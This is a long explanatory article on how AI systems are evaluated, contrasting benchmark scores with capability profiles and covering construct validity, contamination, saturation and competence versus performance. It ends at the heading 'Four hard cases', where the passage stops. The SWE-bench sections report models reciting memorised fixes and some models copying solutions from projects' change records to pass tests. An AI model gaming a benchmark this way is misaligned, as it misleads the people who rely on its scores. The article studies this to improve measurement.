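# What benchmark scores leave out: measuring the capabilities of AI systems

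## Tasks, benchmarks and capabilities

AI evaluation means finding out what an artificial intelligence system can do by giving it problems and scoring the results. The most common tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a new language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and hold a conversation), and buyers, journalists and governments use those scores to judge how much the technology has progressed. Many researchers think the scores leave out too much. They would describe a system by its level on each of several underlying capabilities, such as reasoning, memory or planning, much as a doctor reports a patient's eyesight, hearing and blood pressure separately. Others reply that one overall number is nearly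 as informative. To follow the disagreement, readers need to distinguish a few terms that people often use interchangeably.

### How a benchmark works

A task is a kind of problem, such as answering exam questions or fixing software bugs, and an item is a single problem within a test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a more abstract phenomenon. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is giving short answers to grade-school mathematics word problems, and the metric is exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches the stored one. About four in five of the reviewed benchmarks use exact matching for at least some of their items.

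A benchmark score is a system's performance, meaning its result on a given set of items under given conditions. These conditions include the wording of the instructions, the time the model may spend and any tools it may use, and they can matter more than one might expect. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, states in its best-practice advice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), that a prompt that suits a model badly gives little information about what that model could do with a better one.

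A benchmark's items are a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Benchmark authors write new items by hand, reuse old benchmarks, borrow from human exams or have a language model generate them, and many mix these methods. The choice of method affects what the items test. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME problems is a poor guide to how well it would handle harder numbers.

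*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is the share of a benchmark's questions that a model answers correctly, and generalized accuracy is the share it would answer correctly across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is always less certain because it must account for chance in which questions were selected. One model can therefore be reliably ahead of another on the benchmark without being reliably ahead on questions of that kind. Readers of a typical benchmark paper cannot check for this, because only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

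José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia who has worked on these questions since the 1990s, gives the usual scoring rule as a formula. As Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, writes it, the score of a system π is

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over every item μ in the set M.

R is the result on one item. E is the expected value, which the formula needs because the same system may answer the same question differently each time. The weight p(μ) is how much the item counts. An ordinary benchmark gives every item the same weight, so the formula reduces to the percentage correct. The score depends on M and p as well as on π, so changing the mix of items can change the score of the same system.

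### From performance to capability

Addition gives a simple example of what stays the same when a benchmark changes. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with José Hernández-Orallo*, Hernández-Orallo and Steffen discuss a system that can add numbers of up to five digits within ten seconds. Suppose it always succeeds up to that length and always fails beyond it. It scores 50% on a benchmark with equal numbers of sums of each length from one to ten digits, 83% if the benchmark stops at six digits, and 100% if it stops at five. The description "up to five digits in ten seconds" fits all three scores and predicts the score on any other mix of sums. It states a capability, which is a property of the system that explains its performance. More interesting capabilities explain performance across many different tasks.

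Real systems have no such sharp cutoff, and the number of digits is only a rough guide to difficulty (11111 plus 22222 is long but easy). Stating a capability in this way also requires first ordering the items by difficulty, which for reasoning or planning is far harder than counting digits.

A driving test shows the same difference between performance and capability. The examiner watches a candidate for about half an hour and marks the faults. Those marks record performance on one route, in one car and in that morning's weather. The licensing authority cares about driving skill, which nobody observes directly and which would explain why the same person later copes with an unfamiliar motorway in the rain. The test result can overstate or understate that skill. A learner who has rehearsed the local test route twenty times may pass without being able to drive anywhere else, and a good driver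 may fail from nerves. Benchmark scores can mislead in the same two ways. A model trained on the test questions will score higher than it would on fresh ones, and a model that can produce the right answer may lose the mark by presenting it in the wrong format.

Most countries test more than driving itself before granting a licence. Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, describes a licence test as usually also checking reaction time, eyesight and knowledge of signs and rules. Together, the results form a small capability profile, which gives a separate estimated level for each capability instead of a total. Two candidates might make the same number of faults on the road, one because she sees badly and the other because he does not know the signs. Their profiles would be more useful than their fault counts for predicting which of them would struggle at night.

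The test also depends on many abilities that no examiner checks. In Hernández-Orallo's example, an employer who hires a lorry driver assumes that the applicant can understand an order from the boss. That assumption is safe for people but not for a machine that passed the same test, and much of the trouble with benchmark scores comes from readers who make the same assumption about machines.

### Constructs and construct validity

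Driving skill is what psychologists call a construct, a property that nobody can observe directly and that testers infer from results. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the standard account, defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". It also explains why testers need constructs. Using a questionnaire to predict how much students' palms will sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam takes only a correlation, not a theory. But a counsellor has to forecast how someone will behave in situations for which no one has computed a correlation, and that requires the idea of anxiety. A hospital or a bank deciding whether to use an AI system is in much the same position, because its own work is almost never on the benchmark.

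Construct validity is how far a test measures the construct it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl thought that researchers build it up over time, and they used temperature as an example. The concept began with the observation that some things feel hotter than others. A column of mercury does not look like a measure of hotness, but its expansion agreed with touch, different observers read the same value from it, and it gave nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. Eventually physicists had a theory that explained why the mercury rose, and by then they trusted the thermometer over touch when the two disagreed.

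Most AI benchmarks are at an early stage of this process. Bean and colleagues found that 53% of the articles in their review offered evidence of construct validity. That count is generous because it includes articles that merely suggested their design captured what users want. Most of the articles defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness".

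Broader claims about what a benchmark measures need more evidence. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions as an example of a construct. This is hardly more than a name for the task, so a good sample of such questions provides most of the evidence needed to justify it. "Scientific reasoning" would be a much larger claim on the same data, because it also implies some ability to design experiments and notice errors, which a high score on exam questions doesn't establish. Many disputes over what a benchmark shows begin when people move from the narrower construct to the broader one.

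### From single-purpose programs to general ones

For most of the history of AI, the difference between performance and capability mattered little in practice. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, defined AI in 1968 as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. By that definition, progress is measured by the tasks machines have done. *Artificial Intelligence Evaluation*, a set of lecture slides by Hernández-Orallo (2014), lists several: noughts and crosses in the 1960s, draughts and bridge over the next two decades, chess in 1997, and a television quiz in 2011. Each was done by a different program, and no program could do, or learn to do, all the others.

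A task score was close to a full description of a program of that kind. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, only played chess, so a measure of its playing strength left out very little that a user would want to know. The score was uninformative about anything beyond chess, but this misled only people who took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence. Go, for example, is also a board game for two players with no hidden information, yet AI took about twenty more years to reach the level of the best humans at it, and the methods that succeeded were very different.

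A benchmark score cannot fully describe a general-purpose model, because people bring it tasks that its developers never listed, and no collection of benchmarks can include them all in advance. In the interview with Steffen, Hernández-Orallo called language models the first systems that are really general, but he distinguished generality from capability. An assistant who will run any simple errand is general but not very capable. An average score over many tasks cannot distinguish that assistant from a specialist who does a few of the tasks superbly and the others not at all.

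*Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) contrasts task-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does the job it was designed for, with ability-oriented evaluation, which describes a system by its cognitive abilities. The earlier lecture text on which the article draws assigns the first to specialised systems and the second to general ones. It defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. Tasks are therefore the instruments used to measure abilities. An ability can be necessary for a task without being sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving.

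The distinction between tasks and abilities is not sharp. Hernández-Orallo argued that the programs in a planning competition were performing a task, not drawing on an ability to plan, because they could not recognise when a new problem called for planning and their designers had made that decision for them. He also treated the difference as one of degree, since a class of tasks can be widened step by step until it counts as an ability. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, goes further and objects that the division does not map neatly onto real systems. It warns that testers who assume by default that task-level evaluation is enough may collect isolated successes and miss whatever lets a system cope with variation and change.

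### Universal psychometrics

Psychometrics measures mental attributes in people, and researchers who study animal minds have developed their own tests. In a report written about ten years before it went online, Hernandez-Orallo, Dowe and Hernandez-Lloreda (2022) proposed "universal psychometrics", a single discipline for people, animals and machines. It would cover the "machine kingdom", which includes any individual or group, whether biological, artificial or a mixture. Mixtures were a large part of the motive, because separate tests for humans, animals and machines would not fit a person who works through an AI tool, or a swarm of cooperating programs.

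In human testing, an item is difficult if many people fail it, so the scale depends on who took the test. Universal psychometrics would instead compute difficulty from the task itself, roughly from how long a program must be, and how long it must run, to solve it. An ability then becomes a class of tasks that the tester can specify mathematically. In principle, a rat, a child and a robot can be placed on the same scale, each tested through an interface that suits it.

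An early trial, which ran in 2010 and 2011, was only partly successful. The researchers gave one test, through two different interfaces, to human volunteers and to Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns by trial and error. The results made sense within each group, but comparing the groups did not reveal the actual difference between a person and a very limited program. Hernández-Orallo attributed this to simplifications in the prototype. Its patterns were too simple, it contained no noise, which favoured the algorithm, and it contained no other agents to deal with. Those simplifications may explain the result, but he also identified a deeper obstacle. Human tests work because they are highly specialised for humans, and the less a tester can assume about the subject, the harder it is to build any test.

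### Three open questions

Task scores might be enough after all. Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends them for organisations short of time, expertise or money, but notes that they cannot meet every purpose. If scores on very different benchmarks rise and fall together, a general factor, meaning a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the variation, might describe a system nearly as well as a profile.

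If benchmark scores are not enough, researchers have to decide which capabilities to measure instead. Psychologists have lists of abilities based on a century of human testing. Hernández-Orallo merged several of these lists with categories from animal research and AI into fourteen abilities, keeping two abilities separate wherever a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. A human list alone may not suit machines, because some abilities may occur together in people only because of how humans are made, and machines may have capabilities that no human list includes.

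It is hard to tell whether a proposed capability is real, since any group of tests can be given a name. *Validity*, a Stanford textbook chapter, sets two conditions for a valid test. The construct being measured must exist independently of the measurement, and differences in the construct must cause the differences in scores, not just correlate with them. If "reasoning" is a loose name for several independent abilities, no test can validly measure it, however carefully the items are chosen.

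## The argument that task scores are not enough

A task score depends on the benchmark's mix of items as well as on the system. Most benchmarks combine several demands, so a score does not show which capability was present or missing. Systems can also reach the same score by different routes, including having seen the answers. Scores are therefore poor predictors of performance on new tasks. Burden (2024) presents much of this argument in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, and holds that people evaluate systems mainly to predict how they will perform outside the test. Anyone who wants only a record of past results can accept the argument and go on using scores as before.

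### The mix of items

Changing a benchmark's mix of easy and hard items can reverse the ranking of two systems, even if the systems stay the same. Suppose system A solves 90% of easy items and 30% of hard ones, while system B solves 70% of both. If 80% of the items are easy, A scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78% and beats B, which scores 70%. If only 20% are easy, A scores 42% and B still scores 70%. The two tie when two-thirds of the items are easy. Burden adds that a system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50%, but both may be poor if the items were trivial, so even a clear lead does not show how capable a system is.

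In October 2026, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released a harder version of its coding benchmark. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives the scores of six models on both versions. SWE-2 beat Grok 4.7 on the old version, by 50.0% to 47.6%, but lost to it on the new one, by 23.9% to 28.6%. The new tasks are larger, with model solutions that change 67% more files on average. Cognition also raised its grading standards, so the larger tasks may not be the only cause of the reversal. The five models other than SWE-2 finished in the same order on both versions.

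That stability is the basis of a serious objection. Pairs like A and B may be rare, and if they are, an average over many benchmarks will rank systems well whatever the mix. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed the 96 model configurations (each one model at one effort setting) that had scores on all twelve chosen benchmarks on a public leaderboard in July 2026. The average correlation between the rankings on two benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 would mean identical order, and every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. The average correlation would be much lower if reversals were common. An average score is therefore a good guide for someone who wants to know roughly which systems are strongest, and the first premise gives little reason to distrust it.

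It is less useful for choosing between two closely ranked systems, which is the choice most buyers face. Zhu also found that three statistical factors predicted scores on a withheld benchmark a little better than one did, but one factor did better under a different type of prediction model. A correct ranking also doesn't establish how high the scores themselves should be. SWE-2's score more than halved between the two versions of FrontierCode, and nobody could have predicted that from a ranking on the old version.

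A simple fix is to report scores on easy and hard items separately. This would fully solve the problem for A and B, since A's scores of 90 and 30 and B's scores of 70 and 70 stay the same whatever the mix of easy and hard items. But it works only if "hard" means the same thing on the next benchmark, and items can be hard for quite different reasons.

### Several demands at once

GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems from the previous section, is a simple case. Its makers attributed the difficulty to reading comprehension and logical reasoning. The problems also require arithmetic, which the makers considered a distraction, so they gave their own model a calculator. A model that fails a problem may have misread the question, reasoned badly or made an arithmetic mistake. Success is more informative than failure, because a model that solved a problem by working it out must have had enough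 of every ability the problem required.

Mixtures of this kind are the norm. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 61% measure something defined as a composite of several parts. About a fifth require answers in a strict machine-readable format such as JSON, so scores also depend on the ability to follow that format. The mixing matters more because, as the previous section reported, only about half of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity.

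*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapts a check from the social sciences, which holds that tests of the same construct should agree with one another and agree less with tests of other constructs. The team ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. The capability benchmarks often failed the check. Model rankings on two benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as rankings on two benchmarks for the same capability. In some cases, benchmarks that shared an answer format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a construct.

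BBQ is a set of questions meant to reveal social bias, but models' accuracy on it tracked their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. As Desai and colleagues point out, developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model. A reader could therefore easily conclude that a model is less biased when it is just better at reasoning.

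A benchmark that tests several skills at once can still give a useful score if it combines them in the same proportions as the job. A bookkeeper has to read, reason and add, and the employer of a bad one may not care which of the three was lacking. The score is less useful when the proportions differ or when somebody wants to fix a failure. Suppose two systems both score 60% on word problems, one because it misreads questions and the other because it adds badly. A calculator would help only the second. Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing the skills that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure, and adjusting for them. Other researchers rate how much of each capability every item demands, a method that a later section describes.

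The results from Desai and colleagues could also mean that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agree because there is only one capability to measure. Their data cannot settle this, because the open models in the study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and almost any two tests would probably put models of such different sizes in a similar order.

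### Different routes to the same score

A language model can reach a correct answer by reasoning, completing a memorised pattern, recalling a similar example, searching with a tool or lucky association. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) lists these routes and points out that a single accuracy score does not distinguish between them. Psychologists encountered this problem long ago with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' movements.

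Among the ways a score can mislead, AI researchers worry most about contamination, where test items or their answers were in the material a model learned from. Bean and colleagues think it likely even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower process that can happen without contamination. Developers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark and drop the rest, so over the years their methods come to fit that benchmark in particular. When other researchers gave models newly written questions of the same kind as those in the GSM8K benchmark, the models did markedly worse than on the originals.

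The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives the project's code and a written report of something that needs fixing, and it must change the code to fix it. Automated tests that the model never sees then check whether the fix works. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers had removed faulty problems from a larger set, and AI companies routinely quoted scores on it when they launched new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same.

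OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many of the benchmark's problems are faulty. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark was limiting progress. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4%. The most common fault was a test that required an arbitrary detail. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the problem description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

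The second reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the problems over as many as 15 turns. All three reproduced some of the original fixes, or details of the problem descriptions, from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem's description and the human-written fix, down to the line numbers, when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description did not, and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

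The two faults made each other worse. The auditors' 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, so a model working only from the descriptions was unlikely to score much above 84%. With the leading score already at 81%, the easiest way left to gain points was to remember details that the descriptions omitted.

OpenAI chose the audited problems because models failed them, so the fault rate across the whole benchmark is certainly lower than 59.4%. Even so, the 82 faulty problems alone make up a larger share of the benchmark than an earlier outside estimate of 5–10%. That estimate appears in *SWE-bench Verified*, a page where the research group Epoch AI publishes its own test results. Epoch AI once described this error rate as relatively low, but the page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Scores on the page rose significantly in February 2026 after Epoch AI upgraded its harness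 (the prompts, tools and software around a model) and its testing environment, and raised the limits on how much text a model could use. The scores therefore depended on the testers' setup as well as on the model and the problems.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but in July its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. OpenAI withdrew its endorsement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes, instead of reasoning them out or recalling them from memory.

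Defenders of benchmarks can fairly reply that these are faults of particular tests, and that better tests would fix them. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked items and a second score on a cleaner subset where one exists. This would have exposed most of the problems with SWE-bench Verified, but any public item can still end up in later training data. Keeping the items private may not be enough either. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that benchmarks with private items had lost their ability to distinguish between the leading models about as often as public ones, though only four of the 60 benchmarks in its sample were private.

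Even clean tests can lose the power to distinguish the best models, a problem called saturation. For each of 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues took the five best models and divided the gap between first and fifth place by its statistical uncertainty. They defined a saturation index as exp(−R²), where R is that ratio, so the index approaches 1 as the gap disappears. The index was 0.7 or more, which they class as high, on 29 of the benchmarks.

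That count allows generously for uncertainty, because the formula uses the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. A 500-item benchmark is treated as if it had about 22. If the leading models score around 80% on it, a gap of seven points between first and fifth still counts as high saturation. Under the ordinary formula, the gap would have to shrink to about one and a half points. When the team tried the ordinary formula, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% of them remained in the same category, so "nearly half are saturated" is a rough figure.

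Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the best systems may score near the ceiling of a valid test simply because they have mastered the task. But equal scores can also conceal differences. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers collected correct solutions to items that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly. A judge model compared these solutions in pairs, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how 16 newer models would do on harder items. The error was 5.3 times smaller than for a prediction from the scores alone. That baseline was weak, however, because with every answer correct it could only guess the average level of the earlier models. The method was also unreliable, and in mathematics and science it failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods tested. Solutions do contain information that scores omit,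 but a harder test would reveal the same differences more simply.

### From one task to another

The first three steps don't prove the fourth, because they show only that a score could mislead on a new task. Scores might still carry over well if all capabilities rose and fell together and no model had seen the test items, so researchers have to measure how well they carry over.

METR (2026), a study by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked whether a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified can really resolve 60% of such problems. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers also reviewed a sample of human fixes that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. After METR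 adjusted for this inconsistency, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the automated tests, and their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

Both judges assessed the same code for the same problems. Some rejected fixes were badly written, some broke something else, and some did not solve the problem. Subtracting 24 points from every score would not correct for the gap, because the models failed in different ways. GPT-5, for example, was considerably weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models in the study. METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do, because they had one attempt each and, unlike a human programmer, no chance to respond to comments. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the faults. The newest model tested dated from late 2025, so the gap may well differ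 for current models. METR also says that benchmarks remain useful for comparing models.

Most benchmarks require readers to extrapolate further than this, since fewer than 10% of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed use complete real-world tasks. People also give general-purpose systems odd combinations of tasks, such as Burden's example of solving an equation through poetry in Latin, and there are too many combinations to test them all. If tasks vary in three respects with ten possibilities for each, there are a thousand combinations, and with six respects there are a million.

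The best objection to this argument is that many users do not need to infer capabilities from task scores. An insurer that wants a model to sort incoming letters, for example, can take 500 of last month's letters, have its staff sort them, and count how often the model agrees. The sample has the right mix of letters because it comes from the insurer's own mail. The insurer does not need to know which capabilities the sorting requires, and the model is unlikely to have seen the letters because they were never public. The first three premises therefore give little reason to doubt this score. Tests built from paid work, which a later section covers, apply the same idea on a larger scale.

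The difficulties return when the work changes. After a storm, the letters may be longer, angrier and about several claims. A type of letter that makes up 1% of the post will appear about five times in the insurer's sample of 500, too few to show whether the model can handle it. The insurer may also want to use the model to draft replies, and the sample provides almost no evidence of how well it would do that.

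### How much the argument establishes

By this argument, a score on clean items supports claims about other items of the same kind, tested in the same way, allowing for chance variation. An average over many benchmarks supports a rough ranking of systems. Neither is enough to forecast a success rate on work with a different mix of demands, or to explain why a system failed.

This limitation is real, but it does not prove that a capability profile would do better. Researchers also estimate profiles from item scores, so a model that has memorised the answers will look as strong in a profile as in a total. A profile also needs more data and more assumptions, including a defensible list of capabilities. The added complexity is justified only if the profile predicts results on new tasks better than the average score does. Zhu found that several factors had a modest, unstable advantage over one,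 which suggests that better prediction is not guaranteed.

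## What it means for a system to have a capability

Estimating a system's level on a capability requires first deciding what counts as having it. A capability is a property that explains performance across many tasks, but this definition leaves some cases unsettled. In these cases, people can agree on every score and still disagree about what the model can do. For example, a model may solve a problem only when the question is worded a particular way, or only once in a hundred tries. It may need a calculator, or it may be able to do the task but decline.

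### Performance and competence

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it. A native speaker who once says "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should apply the distinction to machines, which may also fail for reasons that have little to do with the capability being tested.

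Psychologists test whether something other than a missing ability caused a failure by removing the suspected obstacle. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Their clumsiness had hidden what they knew. The same method can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

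Firestone gives a machine example of each kind. Image-recognition networks confidently labelled some patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and when researchers gave people the same restriction, people agreed with the networks more often than expected by chance. Another team trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. People find this task trivial with the same two answers to choose from, so Firestone concludes that the networks, a type common at the time, really lacked something.

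In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define a language model's competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, a definition that doesn't mention knowledge. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can make a competent model fail. The test may make an extra demand, as when researchers ask a model which of two sentences is better English. Models often do better if researchers instead compare the probabilities the model gives to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". The model may also have too little computation, and succeed on the same problem when it can take more steps. Finally, another process inside the network may interfere. For example, small networks trained on a form of addition can learn a general method but still give wrong answers for a while because of answers they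 memorised earlier.

Someone could excuse any failure by saying that conditions were not ideal. Millière and Rathkopf limit this excuse by counting something as an obstacle only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the capability under test.

### What "trying" could mean for a model

The conditional analysis is a long-standing philosophical proposal about what it is to be able to do something. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) sets out, a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. This explains why a sleeping pianist still has the ability to play the piano.

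Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the idea to models. On their account, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a way of sampling answers, it reliably succeeds at X across many items when it "tries" to. A model tries to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. They use the word for convenience, and it implies nothing about whether the model has a will.

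They also propose a behavioural test for whether a system is doing X. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to X, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model told to reply 57 to everything gets the sum right but fails the test because its answer stays the same when 23 becomes 24. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 may also say 57, but it fails because its answer can change when the question is only reworded.

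Memorised answers are poor evidence under this test because a model that is reciting will get new items wrong. The test also exposes shortcuts. BERT, an early language model, scored well on judging whether one statement follows from another, largely by using three simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote items on which the rules gave the wrong answer.

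In Harding and Sharadin's procedure, testers run many items under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that don't count as attempts, and see how often the model succeeds on the rest. This can overrate a weak model. If a model that adds poorly answers 57 to one wording of a problem and 59 to another, neither answer counts as an attempt, so the tester discards both instead of counting a mistake. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of items, and a sensible tester would report how many outputs were discarded. The test for attempts is also hard to apply to translation, where almost any change to the sentence changes the right answer. In such cases, Harding and Sharadin suggest examining the model's internal workings.

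### How reliable is reliable enough

*Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness* (Kikkert, 2022) distinguishes two senses of reliability. Local control means a person's success was not luck, because they would also have succeeded if things had been slightly different. Global availability means the person can do the thing in a wide variety of circumstances. A learner driver may park with full control on a quiet street but be unable to park on most others. Running a model repeatedly on nearly identical items mainly tests local control, while varying the items and settings tests global availability.

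Small risks also add up, as Kikkert illustrates with a translator who has a small chance of error on every sentence. If errors are independent, a model that translates each sentence correctly 99% of the time has a 37% chance of translating 100 sentences without a mistake. A claim that a model can translate reliably therefore needs to specify the length of the text as well as the success rate.

Some researchers set explicit thresholds for success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* counts a task as within a model's capability if the model's chance of success is at least δ, and as out of reach if that chance is close to zero. Tasks in between are at the frontier of what the model is learning. No single δ suits every purpose. Harding and Sharadin point out that for a harmful capability, such as producing hate speech, any success at all may be a concern.

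### Propensity, knowledge and mechanism

A propensity is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference mathematically. More of a capability never hurts, so they use a standard formula in which the chance of success only rises:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

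Here θ is the system's level, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply success rises around that difficulty. When θ equals b, the chance is 50%. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, so each item has a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂:

P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

The factor A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 midway between the limits. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula reduces to the one for capability. In one example, a system that prefers red must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red causes a mistake, but the preference has to be much stronger to cause one if the blue pot holds $200.

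The team wrote easy questions so that wrong answers would mostly reflect propensities, and pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either alone. Because the researchers induced these tendencies, the results are weaker evidence about differences that models show without being pushed. The distinction between capability and propensity matters in safety work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats a system's dangerous capabilities and its propensity to use them as separate things to assess.

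A person or an AI system can also have knowledge of a task without the capability to perform it. A retired ski instructor may still know how to ski, and teach it well, after losing the physical ability. Likewise, a model that can state the rules of chess may still make illegal moves.

How a system does something is a separate question from whether it can do it. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explaining an information-processing system, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to AI. The computational level is what problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is how it solves it, and the implementation level is how its physical parts carry this out. A cash register solves the problem of addition, whether it adds in decimal or binary and whether it is made of cogs or chips. Capabilities belong to the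 computational level. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's framework of ten cognitive faculties, likewise describes what a system can do and leaves open how it does it.

How a model gets its answers still matters, because it is evidence of whether the model will succeed on other cases. Millière and Rathkopf would credit a model with addition if it had learned a general method, however unlike the human one, but not if it had only memorised a giant table of sums. Ku and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, an older model, counting the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% when the answer was 29. The likely reason is that 30 appears more often in ordinary text, and a model trained to predict text tends towards common answers. A tester who used only round numbers would have badly overestimated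 GPT-4's ability to count.

### Where the system ends

A chatbot consists of a model, its developer's instructions, tools such as web search, and often filters that block some outputs. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing all of these together, because developers often don't disclose the parts, the parts may be hard to separate, and a result for the model alone would not represent what users get.

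They concede that this has drawbacks. The intelligence attributed to a model would depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If a system can search the web during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures its ability to search. Burnell and colleagues recommend at least giving the people in the comparison group the same tools. That makes the comparison fairer, but the test still measures search rather than memory.

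One reason to test the bare model is that when two systems have different harnesses, a gap between their scores may come from the models or the harnesses. Another is that the same model may go into many products, and a developer can quickly change the tools or filters without changing the model.

Harding and Sharadin define the model narrowly, as the mathematical function that takes text broken into small units and gives a score to every possible next unit. They treat even the rule for choosing a unit from those scores as a background condition. The function can't produce written answers on its own, so any test that uses them includes some harness. Harding and Sharadin accept that the boundary of the model is largely a convention, and suggest treating whatever stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model.

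A hospital buying a finished product should test the whole product. A researcher who wants to know why the product fails also needs results with its tools removed. The two can reach different conclusions about the same system and both be right, as long as each states what the test included.

### Four hard cases

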